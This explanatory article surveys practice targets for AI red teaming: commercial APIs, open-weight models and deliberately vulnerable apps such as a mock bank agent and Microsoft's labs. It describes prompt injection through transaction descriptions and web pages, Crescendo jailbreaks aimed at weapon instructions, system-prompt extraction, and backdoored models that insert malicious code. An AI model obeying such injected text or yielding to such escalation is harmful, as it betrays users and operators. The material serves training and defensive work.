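# Practice targets for AI red teaming: commercial APIs, open-weight models and deliberately vulnerable applications

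## What a practice target is and what it is made of

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system, with permission, to find its flaws before others do. A practice target is a system set up for people or programs to attack so that they can learn how or test their skill. Trainers use practice targets in university courses, conference workshops and hacking competitions. Most targets in this field contain a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some trainers rent the model from a commercial provider, others download one and run it themselves, and some build an application around a model and deliberately plant flaws in it. People disagree about which of these makes the best target.

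Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent is a practice target built around a mock bank. The trainee plays a customer and chats with the bank's assistant, which can look up recent transactions. The exercise is to make the assistant show somebody else's transactions. The security company WithSecure wrote the target for a competition at BSides London, a security conference, in 2023 and later released it as open-source software. The project's README, which Ecosyste.ms' *Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent* page reproduces, lists two flags. A flag is a secret string that the trainer plants in a target, and recovering it proves that the trainee solved the exercise. One flag is among another customer's transactions. The other is a user's password, which the trainee can get by exploiting a much older kind of flaw in the database query behind the transaction lookup.

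### The layers of the mock bank

The model at the centre of the target takes in text and produces more text. By itself, it holds no account data and cannot access any. A practice target has to do its ordinary job before anyone can learn much from attacking it. According to the README, this target should run on GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, two OpenAI models from 2023, because the earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo could not use tools reliably.

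The system prompt comes before the user's messages and holds the operator's instructions. The research behind the target, published by WithSecure Labs, uses a bookshop instead of the bank. The bookshop's system prompt gives the current customer's name and ID number and tells the model to refuse any other ID. Real system prompts contain many rules like this. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), a study of chatbots on live websites, found an instruction to turn away off-topic questions in 97% of the system prompts it recovered.

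A guardrail is a filter or rule outside the model that blocks certain inputs, outputs or actions. Trainers can use guardrails to adjust the difficulty of an exercise. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Playground Labs*, twelve exercises from a course first taught at the Black Hat security conference in 2024, sets one task three times, once with the safety filters off and twice with guardrails for the trainee to get past.

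A bank's assistant also has to answer questions about the bank's fees and card limits, which no general-purpose model learned in training. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds the relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The prompt then contains the documents, the operator's rules and the customer's question in a single stretch of text.

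The model needs a tool to look up transactions. A model that acts in steps by calling tools and reading their results is called an agent. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request for a program to do something, such as query a database. Ordinary software, which WithSecure Labs call the executor, looks for a tool call in the model's output, runs the tool and appends the result to the text. The model then continues from there, without ever accessing the database directly. The mock bank has one tool that returns the current user's ID and another that fetches the transactions for a given ID. Each tool also has permissions, which determine what it will do and on whose behalf.

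The scoring program is separate from the bank. When the goal is to find a flag, scoring takes a few lines of code that compare two strings. Other goals need a judge. For its Black Hat course, Microsoft built a scoring application in which reviewers read and graded the conversations that trainees submitted.

It is not always obvious which layer has failed. In the bookshop, GPT-4 refused a plain request for another customer's orders, as the system prompt required, but complied when the request was worded more deviously. The failure could be attributed to GPT-4, but also to the order tool, which returned the orders for whatever ID the model passed to it. Only an instruction in the system prompt protected the other customers. WithSecure Labs recommends changing the tool rather than the model. The tool should either take the customer's ID from the login session or check the ID supplied by the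 model against the session and reject a mismatch. An attacker who fools the model can then see only their own orders.

### Instructions that arrive as data

Direct prompt injection is input that a user writes to make a model disregard its operator's instructions. A trainee does this by getting the mock bank's assistant to ignore its rule about user IDs. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a document, and the user is often the victim.

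Banks are exposed to indirect prompt injection because anyone who can send a customer money can also write the payment's description. The security firm Blue41 describes this route into a European bank's assistant. The attacker puts instructions in a transaction description. When the customer later asks the assistant a question, its transaction lookup brings the description into the prompt, and the instructions shape the answer. This makes for very convincing phishing, because the answer appears inside the bank's own app and can mention the customer's real transactions.

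Both kinds of injection have the same cause. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt; they only predict what text comes next. The mock bank's password flag requires SQL injection, in which text that should be data becomes part of a database command. A parameterised query fully prevents this by keeping the user's text separate from the command, so the database engine cannot execute it whatever it contains. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix, which would leave designers able only to limit the damage. He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged go-between that outsiders can talk into misusing its privileges.

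How much damage a prompt injection can do depends on what the model is connected to. WithSecure Labs note that an injection often has little practical effect where a model serves a single user and has no access to outside systems. An injection becomes dangerous when a system follows the sequence that Lynch (2025), in *From Prompts to Pwns*, calls the universal antipattern: untrusted input enters the system, a component that can be manipulated processes it, and the result goes to a tool that acts on it. The university course described in *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) gives students a target that contains little beyond this sequence. Its agent has one tool that searches documents and another that runs commands on the computer, and a single poisoned document in the search results is enough to make the agent run an unauthorised command.

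### Forbidden text and forbidden actions

An attacker may want a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a petrol bomb. Getting a model to do this is commonly called jailbreaking. Or the attacker may want an application to do something the user has no permission for, such as showing another customer's transactions.

Different exercises call for different practice targets. Petrol bomb instructions are objectionable whoever asks for them, so a trainer can set that exercise with only a model and a chat window. A list of bank transactions is harmless text, and a banking assistant is supposed to show it to the right customer. Safety training cannot teach the model which account belongs to which customer, because that depends on the login, the database and the permissions. That exercise therefore needs at least a crude simulated banking application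 around the model.

Microsoft's labs mix the two. Going by their descriptions, the trainee has to elicit content that a model should refuse in five of the twelve exercises (in one case, just profanity about inflation), obtain a secret in four, and plant instructions in a mock web page in the other three.

Sources classify prompt injection and jailbreaking differently. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the non-profit that publishes the best-known lists of software security risks, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats them as different techniques. Promptfoo's *LLM red teaming*, the documentation of a testing tool, sorts threats into a model layer and an application layer. It puts prompt injections and jailbreaks in the model layer, and indirect injections and tool misuse in the application layer. The mock bank does not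 fit this scheme well, because the attack on it is a direct injection but the result is unauthorised access to data. It seems safer to sort exercises by what the attacker gains.

Some exercises still fall between the model and the application. In two of Microsoft's labs, the trainee extracts a secret word from the system prompt. The secret belongs to the application, but its only protection is the model following its instructions. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of LLM risks advises designers to assume that outsiders can discover any hidden text around a conversation, and to treat none of it as secret. On that view, the flaw in such an exercise is putting a secret in the prompt, and the fix is to remove it.

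### Why trainers plant flaws

Security trainers were planting flaws in web applications long before they did so in chatbots. Ryan Dewhurst wrote Damn Vulnerable Web Application (DVWA) in 2009 while at university, according to Packt's *Web Vulnerabilities*. Darknet's *Damn Vulnerable Web App* (2009) listed SQL injection, command execution and a login open to password guessing among its flaws, and Kali Linux's *dvwa* page gives its main purpose as letting professionals test their skills and tools "in a legal environment". The great advantage of planted flaws is that the trainer knows they are there, so a trainee who finds nothing has certainly missed something. With an ordinary website, nobody could be sure of that. Known flaws also make it possible to grade programs. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tests AI models on five web applications with 118 known flaws between them,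 all newly written to have more realistic business logic than DVWA.

### Three choices, two of them models

A trainer can choose from three kinds of AI target. The first is a closed API model, which runs on its provider's computers and can be reached only by sending requests. For some years the usual choice was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Microsoft's labs still use as their example. People use "GPT-4o-class" to mean general-purpose commercial models that can use tools. GPT-4o is now an old model, due to shut down on 14 January 2027 according to a thread on OpenAI's community forum.

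An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Trainers often use one from Meta's Llama family or from the French company Mistral. A deliberately vulnerable application is a working program with known flaws planted in it for training, such as the mock bank.

Unlike the other two targets, the vulnerable application needs a model inside it, so anyone who picks it also has to pick a model. WithSecure's bank originally required an OpenAI key, and WithSecure asked in the README for help adapting it to open models. Starlog's *Inside the Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent*, a summary of the project, now lists Mistral's open-weight mistral-nemo as an alternative that runs locally. A newer project, billed as "The DVWA of AI agents" on Socket's *damn-vulnerable-ai-agent* page, also depends on a model. According to Pkg Stats' *damn-vulnerable-ai-agent* page,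 live attacks need a key from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the offline mode shows only static stages. Trainers mainly disagree about which layer matters and who should control it.

Much recent writing supports using a whole application as the practice target. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that AI red teaming has focused on flaws in individual models and neglected the systems that contain them. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (2025) points out that deployed models are often combined with memory systems, retrieval, web access and calls to other software, which bring their own weaknesses. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes it as the flaw that lets a manipulated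 or mistaken model do damage because it has too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. Whoever builds the application decides which functions and permissions the model has and how much autonomy it gets.

But the ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. A practitioner vote carries three-quarters of the weight, and 7,714 recorded incidents carry the rest. Prompt injection kept first place, but Invicti reports that it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes its low rank on incidents to defenders working hard to stop it, which is plausible but hard to check.

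The choice of model also affects how hard the exercise is. In the bookshop exercise, GPT-4 refused the plain request, so the attacker had to find a cleverer approach. A model that followed its system prompt less faithfully might have revealed the orders at once, which would have made the exercise much easier even with the same planted flaw.

Different parties control different parts of a practice target. With a closed API model, the provider decides which versions are available and which attacks its terms allow. With an open-weight model, the trainer running the exercise makes those decisions, within the model's licence, but also has to run the model. Whoever builds the application controls the system prompt, documents, tools and scoring, whichever model it uses.

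## The case for commercial models behind an API

A trainer who picks a closed API model gives up control over the model but avoids most of the work. The provider runs the hardware and supplies the safety filters, so the trainer needs only an API key, a system prompt and a chat page.

### How close the target is to real products

The main argument for commercial models is that many deployed products run on them, so trainees practise on the same component they will meet at work. Public evidence on this comes mostly from counting tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. *State of AI* (2026) analysed traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Proprietary models still handled most of the traffic, but open-weight models handled about a third of it by late 2025.

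Newer figures are less favourable to the argument. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), the share of weekly tokens going to the closed models of the top four US laboratories fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Use of those models still rose nearly fortyfold, because total traffic grew from 0.53 trillion to 58 trillion tokens a week. Neither study counts products, and an agent on long tasks uses far more tokens than a support chatbot. It seems safe to say that deployed products often run on closed models, but no longer that they nearly always do.

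The second argument is reliability, especially in using tools, where GPT-3.5 Turbo fell short in the mock bank. Commercial providers now treat tool use as a standard feature. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists function calling (OpenAI's name for tool calls) and structured outputs for both of its newest models. Structured outputs restrict the model's answer to a format that a program can read.

The argument that commercial models are more capable was stronger in 2023 than it is now. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, and reports that the gap has since narrowed. GPT-4 could already operate a mock bank with two tools in 2023, so a lag of that size hardly matters for such an exercise. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that researchers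 should not prefer a closed model on reported performance alone, because providers disclose too little for a reliable comparison. A trainer can compare models more easily than a scientist can, by running the exercise a few dozen times on each candidate and counting the failures.

Trainers also need no graphics processors, the specialised chips that large models run on. This is convenient, especially for a two-day course in a conference hotel. But trainers can get the same convenience by renting an open-weight model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* points out that companies now sell cheap access to these models, which they run on their own machines.

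### Microsoft's Playground Labs

Microsoft's labs are an example of a whole course built on a closed API model. Amanda Minnich and Gary Lopez, of Microsoft's AI Red Team, taught "AI Red Teaming in Practice" at Black Hat USA 2024. Black Hat's *BHUS24 Training Map* lists two sessions, on 3–4 and 5–6 August. They designed the challenges with Martin Pouliot, who also handled the infrastructure and scoring. Microsoft later released the challenges for anyone to use, and they accompany its ten-part video series *AI Red Teaming 101*, from July 2025.

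| Lab | What the trainee has to do | Difficulty | Safety filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 7 | Get the model to reveal a password file | Easy, medium | Not specified |
| 2, 8 | Extract a secret word from the system prompt | Easy, medium | Not specified |
| 3, 9, 10 | Get petrol bomb instructions over several turns | Easy, medium, hard | Off in 3, guardrails in 9 and 10 |
| 4 | Get instructions for making botulinum toxin over several turns | Easy | Off |
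| 5 | Get profanity about inflation over several turns | Easy | Off |
| 6, 11, 12 | Plant instructions in a mock web page | Easy, medium, hard | Not specified |

Six labs are easy, four are medium and two are hard. Most of the harder ones repeat an earlier goal. Labs 1 and 7, for instance, have the same password file, but the trainee is meant to use social engineering in Lab 1 and combine several techniques in Lab 7.

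Labs 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 use the Crescendo attack, in which the attacker gradually steers the conversation towards the forbidden subject. It works because the attacker asks each time for only a little more than the model has already given, so no single request looks like one the model would refuse. A natural defence is to check the whole conversation rather than just the latest message. Lab 5 lets trainees practise the same technique as Lab 4 without producing instructions for a nerve toxin.

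To run the labs, a trainer needs Docker, which packages programs so that they run the same way on any computer. The trainer also needs an endpoint (a web address that accepts requests) from Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for renting OpenAI's models. The trainer chooses the chat model, and Microsoft gives gpt-4o as the example. The setup also requires a small second model that turns text into lists of numbers, which is the usual way to make documents searchable by meaning. The trainer can then start everything with one command.

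Each challenge gets its own copy of the chat application, so one copy can have a secret in its system prompt while another has a mock web page, and changing one does not affect the rest. A script builds the working setup from a single text file that describes all the challenges, so a trainer can add an exercise without writing a new application.

The scoreboard is optional. By default, trainees see a plain list of challenges that does not track their progress, and they judge their own success. For larger events, Microsoft recommends CTFd, a platform for hacking competitions that keeps a leaderboard. At Black Hat, trainees sent their conversations to human reviewers, who scored them and gave feedback, and the software then submitted the flag to CTFd for them. Human scoring is slow, but it suits goals like profanity about inflation, which have no secret string to check for. The course also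 had exercises in which trainees submitted AI-generated pictures, but these are not among the twelve published.

People can also automate attacks on these targets. At its Build conference in May 2025, Microsoft automated several of the challenges with PyRIT, its open-source tool for testing AI systems at scale. The release includes worked notebooks for them.

### The provider's filters as part of the exercise

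The filters are off in Labs 3 to 5, so only the model's safety training prevents the trainee from getting instructions for the petrol bomb. A success there shows how that training fails over a long conversation. In Labs 9 and 10 the trainee also has to get past guardrails, and so learns how separate defences work together. Someone who solves Lab 3 and then gets stuck on Lab 9 has seen what the guardrails add.

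Commercial APIs can come with filters that few trainers could build themselves. Microsoft uses separate classification models to scan the user's input and the final output for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, and for direct and indirect prompt injection. It can also scan tool calls and their results for agents built with its agent service, though this feature was still in preview in June 2026. A mock bank that runs tool calls with its own code would get only the input and output checks.

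With a few clicks, a trainer could plant an instructive flaw in the filters themselves. When a designer gives an agent its own guardrail, that guardrail completely replaces the one on the underlying model. Suppose the model's guardrail checks for indirect prompt injection, and the designer adds an agent guardrail that checks only for violence. The agent now has no injection check, although the designer may well believe that both guardrails apply. The fix is to include every check the agent needs in its own guardrail.

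Microsoft restricts who can turn off some of these filters, however. According to its *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, in November 2024 only "managed customers" could apply for full control over the content filters. An independent trainer who downloaded the labs might therefore have been unable to run Labs 3 to 5 as designed. Microsoft still requires approval to turn off the harm filters, which matter for the petrol bomb lab. Any customer can switch off Microsoft's prompt shields, which detect prompt injection and matter most for the password labs.

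Microsoft's default settings have also changed. Jailbreak detection was off in November 2024, and the prompt shields are now on. A trainer who accepts the defaults would probably find Lab 1 harder today, even if the lab itself stayed the same.

### What a class costs

Chat models have no memory between requests, so the application resends the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds t tokens, the first request contains t tokens, the second 2t, and so on. Over n turns the input adds up to

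t + 2t + … + nt = t·n(n+1)/2.

If each turn adds 200 tokens and resends the conversation so far, a 40-turn conversation uses 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 164,000 input tokens. At one conversation per challenge, twelve challenges use about 2 million input tokens per trainee, or about 59 million for thirty trainees.

OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, gives $2.00 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, the company's model for everyday work. At that price the class would cost about $118, and on the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra it would cost about $472. At OpenAI's September prices, it would cost about $6 on the small GPT-6 Luna and about $148 on GPT-4o, which OpenAI's *Pricing* still listed at $2.50.

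The formula leaves out the model's replies and the system prompt. Replies cost more per token than input, at $10 per million for Sol, but all 14,400 would add less than $29 even if each used the full 200 tokens of its turn. Models that reason before answering also produce hidden tokens, which count as output and could multiply that figure. Every request also includes the system prompt, which would add another 14.4 million input tokens, or about $29, if it were 1,000 tokens long.

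Caching, by contrast, lowers the bill, and its effect is larger. OpenAI stores the processed beginning of a prompt and, on the GPT-6.2 models, charges 5% of the normal rate when a later request starts with the same text. Storing new text costs 1.25 times the normal rate, and the prompt must be at least 1,024 tokens. In the example, the first five turns are too short to cache and cost the full price for 3,000 tokens. The sixth stores 1,200 tokens for the price of 1,500. Over the remaining 34 turns, storing new text costs the same as 8,500 ordinary tokens, and rereading old text costs the same as 7,650. The total is equivalent to 20,650 ordinary tokens instead of 164,000, and the bill for the class falls to about $15. This is the best case, because a request can miss the cache and editing an earlier message prevents reuse from that point on.

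Forty turns is also a long conversation. TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* reports that participants in a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023 sent 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, or about nine per conversation. Starting a new conversation reduces the cost because the earlier messages are no longer resent with each turn. A trainee who splits the same forty messages into four conversations of ten uses 44,000 tokens per challenge, which lowers the cost for the class to about $32 even without caching.

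Costs break down differently when a program does the attacking. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes a system that searches for prompt injections automatically. While it was learning its strategies, its queries to the target models used about 7.9 million input tokens and cost about $20. The attacking model ran on a flat-rate subscription and would otherwise have accounted for most of the bill. With a class of human attackers, the API is likely to be one of the smaller expenses, costing much less than the time reviewers spend reading the conversations.

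### When quotas stall the class

Rate limits are a more serious practical problem than price. Providers cap the requests and tokens a customer can send per minute. OpenAI applies its caps to the organisation and the project rather than to individual users, so thirty trainees using one key share a single allowance.

This gets worse as the conversations grow. If every trainee sends one message a minute, the class uses 6,000 tokens in the first minute and 240,000 in the fortieth. OpenAI's lowest paid tier for GPT-4o used to allow 30,000 tokens a minute, which this class would reach on its fifth turn. In October 2026 OpenAI merged its five tiers into three, and the lowest now allows a million tokens a minute on its two newest models. On Azure, the quotas Microsoft published in March 2026 allowed a new customer's gpt-4o deployment 300,000 tokens a minute, which is enough for this class only if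 trainees don't send messages much faster than one a minute.

OpenAI counts each request against the quota as the larger of its estimated length and the maximum length the application allows for the answer. If the trainer leaves that maximum at 10,000 tokens, thirty one-line questions use up 300,000 tokens. Failed requests also count towards the limit, so trainees who keep pressing "send" will prolong the stoppage. The usual remedy is to have the application wait longer after each failure and add a small random delay, so that the copies do not all retry at once.

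Microsoft ran into these limits at Black Hat and built a load balancer, a program that sends requests to several Azure endpoints in turn. It used the number of requests each endpoint had left, which Azure returns with each answer. Adding endpoints helps only if they have separate quotas. Azure sets quotas per region, subscription and model, so a trainer can gain capacity by spreading deployments over several regions.

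NorthSec's *AI SecureOps*, a course at a Canadian security conference, asks students to bring their own OpenAI keys. Each student then pays for their own usage and has their own quota, but must open a paid account before the first day. A trainer who shares one account with the class would do better to rehearse at full class size, preferably with long conversations, because a quick test with short ones will not come near the limit.

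### Seeing only inputs and outputs

Critics of closed models object that trainees cannot inspect the parameters or compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. Some attacks use gradients to search for effective text.

Most practical attacks don't require access to a model's internals. One of the eight lessons in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2024) is that you don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system. The paper comes from Microsoft, which sells access to closed models and so may have an interest in this conclusion, but the company's training labs support it. A trainee can attempt all twelve with a chat window and an editable web page. Outsiders attacking a real product built on a closed model can't see the model's internals either, so practicing under the same restriction is more realistic.

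The objection is stronger when the aim is to explain a failure. In an application such as the mock bank, the trainer can log the system prompt, every retrieved document and every tool call. The log would show the model passing another customer's ID to the transaction tool, which is enough to work out a fix. In Lab 3 the only defence is the model's training, and a log contains only the conversation. The trainee learns that the attack worked but can't find out why or fix it. A course on the causes of such failures needs a model whose internals trainees can inspect.

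### Sending prompts to a third party

Everything a trainee types goes to the provider, and people may read some of it. Microsoft monitors the frequency and severity of harmful content in a customer's traffic, and authorised employees may look at prompts and answers that its systems flag. Thirty people spending an afternoon trying to get instructions for a petrol bomb will look very much like abuse, and whether a provider tolerates this depends on its terms.

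Confidentiality is a small risk in a training course. The mock bank's customers and passwords are invented, so there is little to leak unless trainees paste in their employers' documents, which the trainer should forbid at the start. For trainers with stricter requirements, OpenAI charges 10% extra to process requests to its recent models in a chosen region, which would add about $12 to the $118 class. It also offers some organisations Zero Data Retention, although its prompt cache may still hold encrypted intermediate data for a while. On older models that can keep this data for either up to an hour or up to a day, the default for these customers is up to an hour.

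These replies do not apply to a security team that wants to practice attacks on a copy of its own unreleased product containing real documents, or to develop a new attack without revealing it to the model's provider. Such a team has good reason to run the model itself.

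## The case for open-weight models run by the trainer

An open-weight model is a large file that a free program, such as Ollama or llama.cpp, can run. These programs accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so a trainer can often move an application like the mock bank to a local model by changing the address and model name in its settings. The trainer then controls every layer of the target, including the model version, the filters around it and the logs.

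A local model has no filters until the trainer adds some, so a class can attack the unfiltered model in the morning and the filtered one in the afternoon without asking for Microsoft's approval. The provider also can't withdraw a local copy. Mistral's *Models Overview* lists Mistral 7B and Mistral Nemo as deprecated or retired on the company's own service, but a copy of mistral-nemo on a trainer's disk will still run the mock bank. Keeping the same copy also makes it easier to repeat an exercise exactly.

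A local model works without a network connection, which is useful at a conference. But the trainer should hand out the file in advance. If thirty trainees each download a 4.8 GB model over a shared 100-megabit connection, the downloads will take more than three hours.

Prompts also stay private. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that Meta cannot see the prompts or outputs of a downloaded Llama model unless users send them to Meta or publish them. This suits a security team testing an unreleased product. A team that rents the same model from a hosting company loses this privacy, because its prompts go to the host. The model's licence applies whether the team downloads the model or rents it.

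### How much memory a model needs

The memory needed to hold a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 GB. At 4 bits (half a byte), it needs about 4 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger than this because they also store scaling factors and keep some parameters at higher precision. For example, the 16-bit file of OWASP's *Basileak*, a model made for practising prompt injection, is 13.85 GB, which means about 6.9 billion parameters. The 4-bit file is 4.77 GB, or about 5.5 bits per parameter. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model would take 5.5 GB.

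The model also needs working memory for each conversation. To avoid processing the whole conversation again for every new token, the program stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in each layer. For a standard design the memory per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number.

Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, so at two bytes per number its key-value cache takes up 131,072 bytes per token. A conversation of forty turns at 200 tokens each takes about 1 GB, and thirty such conversations take about 31 GB. A class's conversations can therefore need twice as much memory as the 16-bit model itself.

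Newer designs need much less memory per conversation. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, has about 30 billion parameters and 52 layers, but only two key-value heads. Three out of every four layers cover just the last 2,048 tokens. The same thirty conversations take about 5.7 GB, based on the figures in Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains that sixteen query heads share each key-value head, which cuts this memory by a factor of sixteen. Without the sharing, the class would need about 90 GB.

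The smaller of Meta's two 4-bit files is 16.8 GB, so the model and the class would need about 22.5 GB of memory. That just fits on a 24 GB graphics card. But Muse Glimmer always reasons before it answers, and the reasoning also takes up memory, so 32 GB would be safer.

### What quantisation may change

Quantisation means storing parameters with fewer bits. A typical 4-bit method divides the parameters into small blocks, stores a scaling factor for each block, and rounds every parameter to one of sixteen levels. The rounding slightly changes the probability the model gives to each possible next token.

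The loss can be very small for ordinary work. Meta measured an average drop of 1.0% across fifteen common benchmarks for the 16.8 GB version of Muse Glimmer, and 0.2% for a 19.7 GB version. But an average can hide a larger drop on one kind of task, and these benchmarks measure accuracy rather than resistance to attack. An attacker tries to push the model to the point where refusing and complying are about equally likely. A small change in the probabilities could matter much more there than on a question the model would answer correctly either way.

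The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. A rate measured on the 16-bit model may not hold for the 4-bit one, so the trainer should test the exercise on the same file that the trainees will use.

### Where Llama and Mistral stand now

Many older exercises call for "a Llama" or "a Mistral", but both families have changed a lot. Llama 4, from April 2025, is still the newest Llama. Meta then turned to a new family, Muse, and released its first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) describes the release of Muse Glimmer that August as part of a renewed commitment to open weights. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October.

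Mistral released the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 29 October 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Its small Ministral 3 models date from December 2025 and remain in its line-up. The table applies the formula for weights to both families and excludes working memory.

| Model | Released | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
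| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 109 billion | 218 GB | 55 GB |
| Ministral 3 8B | December 2025 | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Mistral Small 4 | March 2026 | 119 billion | 238 GB | 60 GB |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816 billion | 1,632 GB | 408 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |

A model's name is a poor guide to its size. Mistral (2026) recommends at least four H100s, which are data-centre processors with 80 GB of memory each, for Mistral Small 4. The model uses only about 6 billion of its parameters for each token, which makes it fast, but all 119 billion have to be in memory. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises the model as running on a desktop, by which Meta means two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each, and even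 together these could not hold the model at 16 bits per parameter.

Of these two families, Ministral 3 is the realistic choice for trainees' own laptops. Mistral (2025) released it in versions with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. A trainer with one good graphics card can use Muse Glimmer.

The models also differ in how readily they refuse. Mistral's *Model weights*, an older page covering Mistral 7B and Mistral Nemo, says the company did not tune its open models for safety, so that users could test their own moderation. A trainee might get petrol bomb instructions from one of these models just by asking, which would give them little practice at getting past refusals. By contrast, Mistral reports that Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking, on average across three public test sets.

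### Local hardware against the API bill

Running a model locally avoids per-request fees, but it will rarely save money for a single class. The class of thirty would cost about $118 on GPT-6.2 Sol, or about $15 with ideal caching. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card with 32 GB of memory, launched at $1,999 in January 2025. At that price, ignoring electricity and the rest of the computer, the card would pay for itself after 17 classes at the full rate or 133 with ideal caching.

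The card compares even less favorably with a rented open-weight model. Mistral listed Ministral 3 8B at $0.15 per million tokens for both input and output when it launched. At that price, the whole class would cost about $9, and the card would need more than 200 classes to break even. Renting a processor by the hour falls in between. If an H100 costs $3 an hour, two eight-hour days come to $48.

The card also has to generate replies fast enough for the whole class. Meta measured Muse Glimmer on an RTX 5090 at 75 tokens per second, or 233 with a small helper model that guesses several tokens ahead for the main model to check. If thirty trainees each send one message a minute and the card answers them one at a time, it can generate only about 150 tokens per reply, or about 470 with the helper. Muse Glimmer could easily use that many on reasoning alone. Serving programs raise the card's total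 output by processing many requests together, so that reading the weights once produces a token for every conversation. The trainer can also reduce the amount of reasoning but can't turn it off.

Running the model on trainees' own laptops costs the trainer nothing, but it can be slow. AI Goat, a practice target that runs Mistral 7B on the trainee's machine, takes 10 to 30 seconds to reply without a graphics processor and 1 to 3 seconds with one. A trainee who sent forty messages in each of twelve challenges would spend between 80 minutes and four hours waiting for replies on a laptop without a graphics processor.

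Avoiding a per-token fee matters more when attacks are automated. At 233 tokens per second, one card could generate about 600 million tokens in a month. The same output would cost about $6,000 on GPT-6.2 Sol, but only about $360 at the $0.60 per million tokens that Mistral listed for Mistral Small 4. A team that runs attacks around the clock can therefore save money by switching from an expensive closed model to an open-weight one. Buying hardware instead of paying for a hosted open-weight model saves much less, so control and privacy are better reasons to buy.

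### What access to the weights adds

With an open-weight model, a trainee who has solved Microsoft's Lab 3 has several ways to find out why the attack worked.

The simplest exercise is to read the token probabilities. The probability that a model begins its reply with a refusal might be 99% or 55%. The trainee sees the same refusal either way, but at 55% the attack came close, and a small change might be enough. Some closed APIs also return probabilities for the few most likely tokens, so this exercise doesn't strictly need the weights.

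When the trainer runs an open-weight model, a trainee can record its activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a prompt. The trainee can compare activations for requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers, and look for a pattern that separates the two. They can then check whether that pattern fades during a Crescendo conversation, in which the requests escalate gradually. If suppressing the pattern stops the refusals, that is good evidence that the pattern helps cause them.

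Gradients show the trainee which parts of a prompt most affected the answer, and a program that uses them needs far fewer attempts to find an attack than trial and error does. A course on automated attacks, or on defences against them, needs a model that exposes its gradients.

Finally, the trainee can try to repair the model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on new examples. After breaking the model with Crescendo, a trainee could train it on conversations that end in a refusal, attack it again, and check whether it has started refusing harmless questions. Fine-tuning takes more memory than running the model. Full fine-tuning with a common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages, or about 474 GB for Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face gives eight H100s as the practical minimum. One H100 is enough for LoRA,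 which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

Trainers can also use fine-tuning to teach a class about tampered models. Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes tampering with five open-weight models to make them insert malicious code into particular software projects. Mada warns that you can't tell from clean-looking output whether someone has tampered with the weights. A class could compare a tampered model with the original and see how little ordinary testing reveals. The practical precaution is to download models from their developer and check the file against the published checksum.

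Most application flaws, such as the mock bank's, need none of this, because the log of tool calls is enough.

### Basileak and LLMGoat

Basileak is a deliberately vulnerable version of Falcon 7B, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. It was fine-tuned to give in to twelve kinds of prompt injection, including claims of authority, false urgency and requests for a summary. It plays a failed samurai guarding a vault of secrets, all of which are invented flags.

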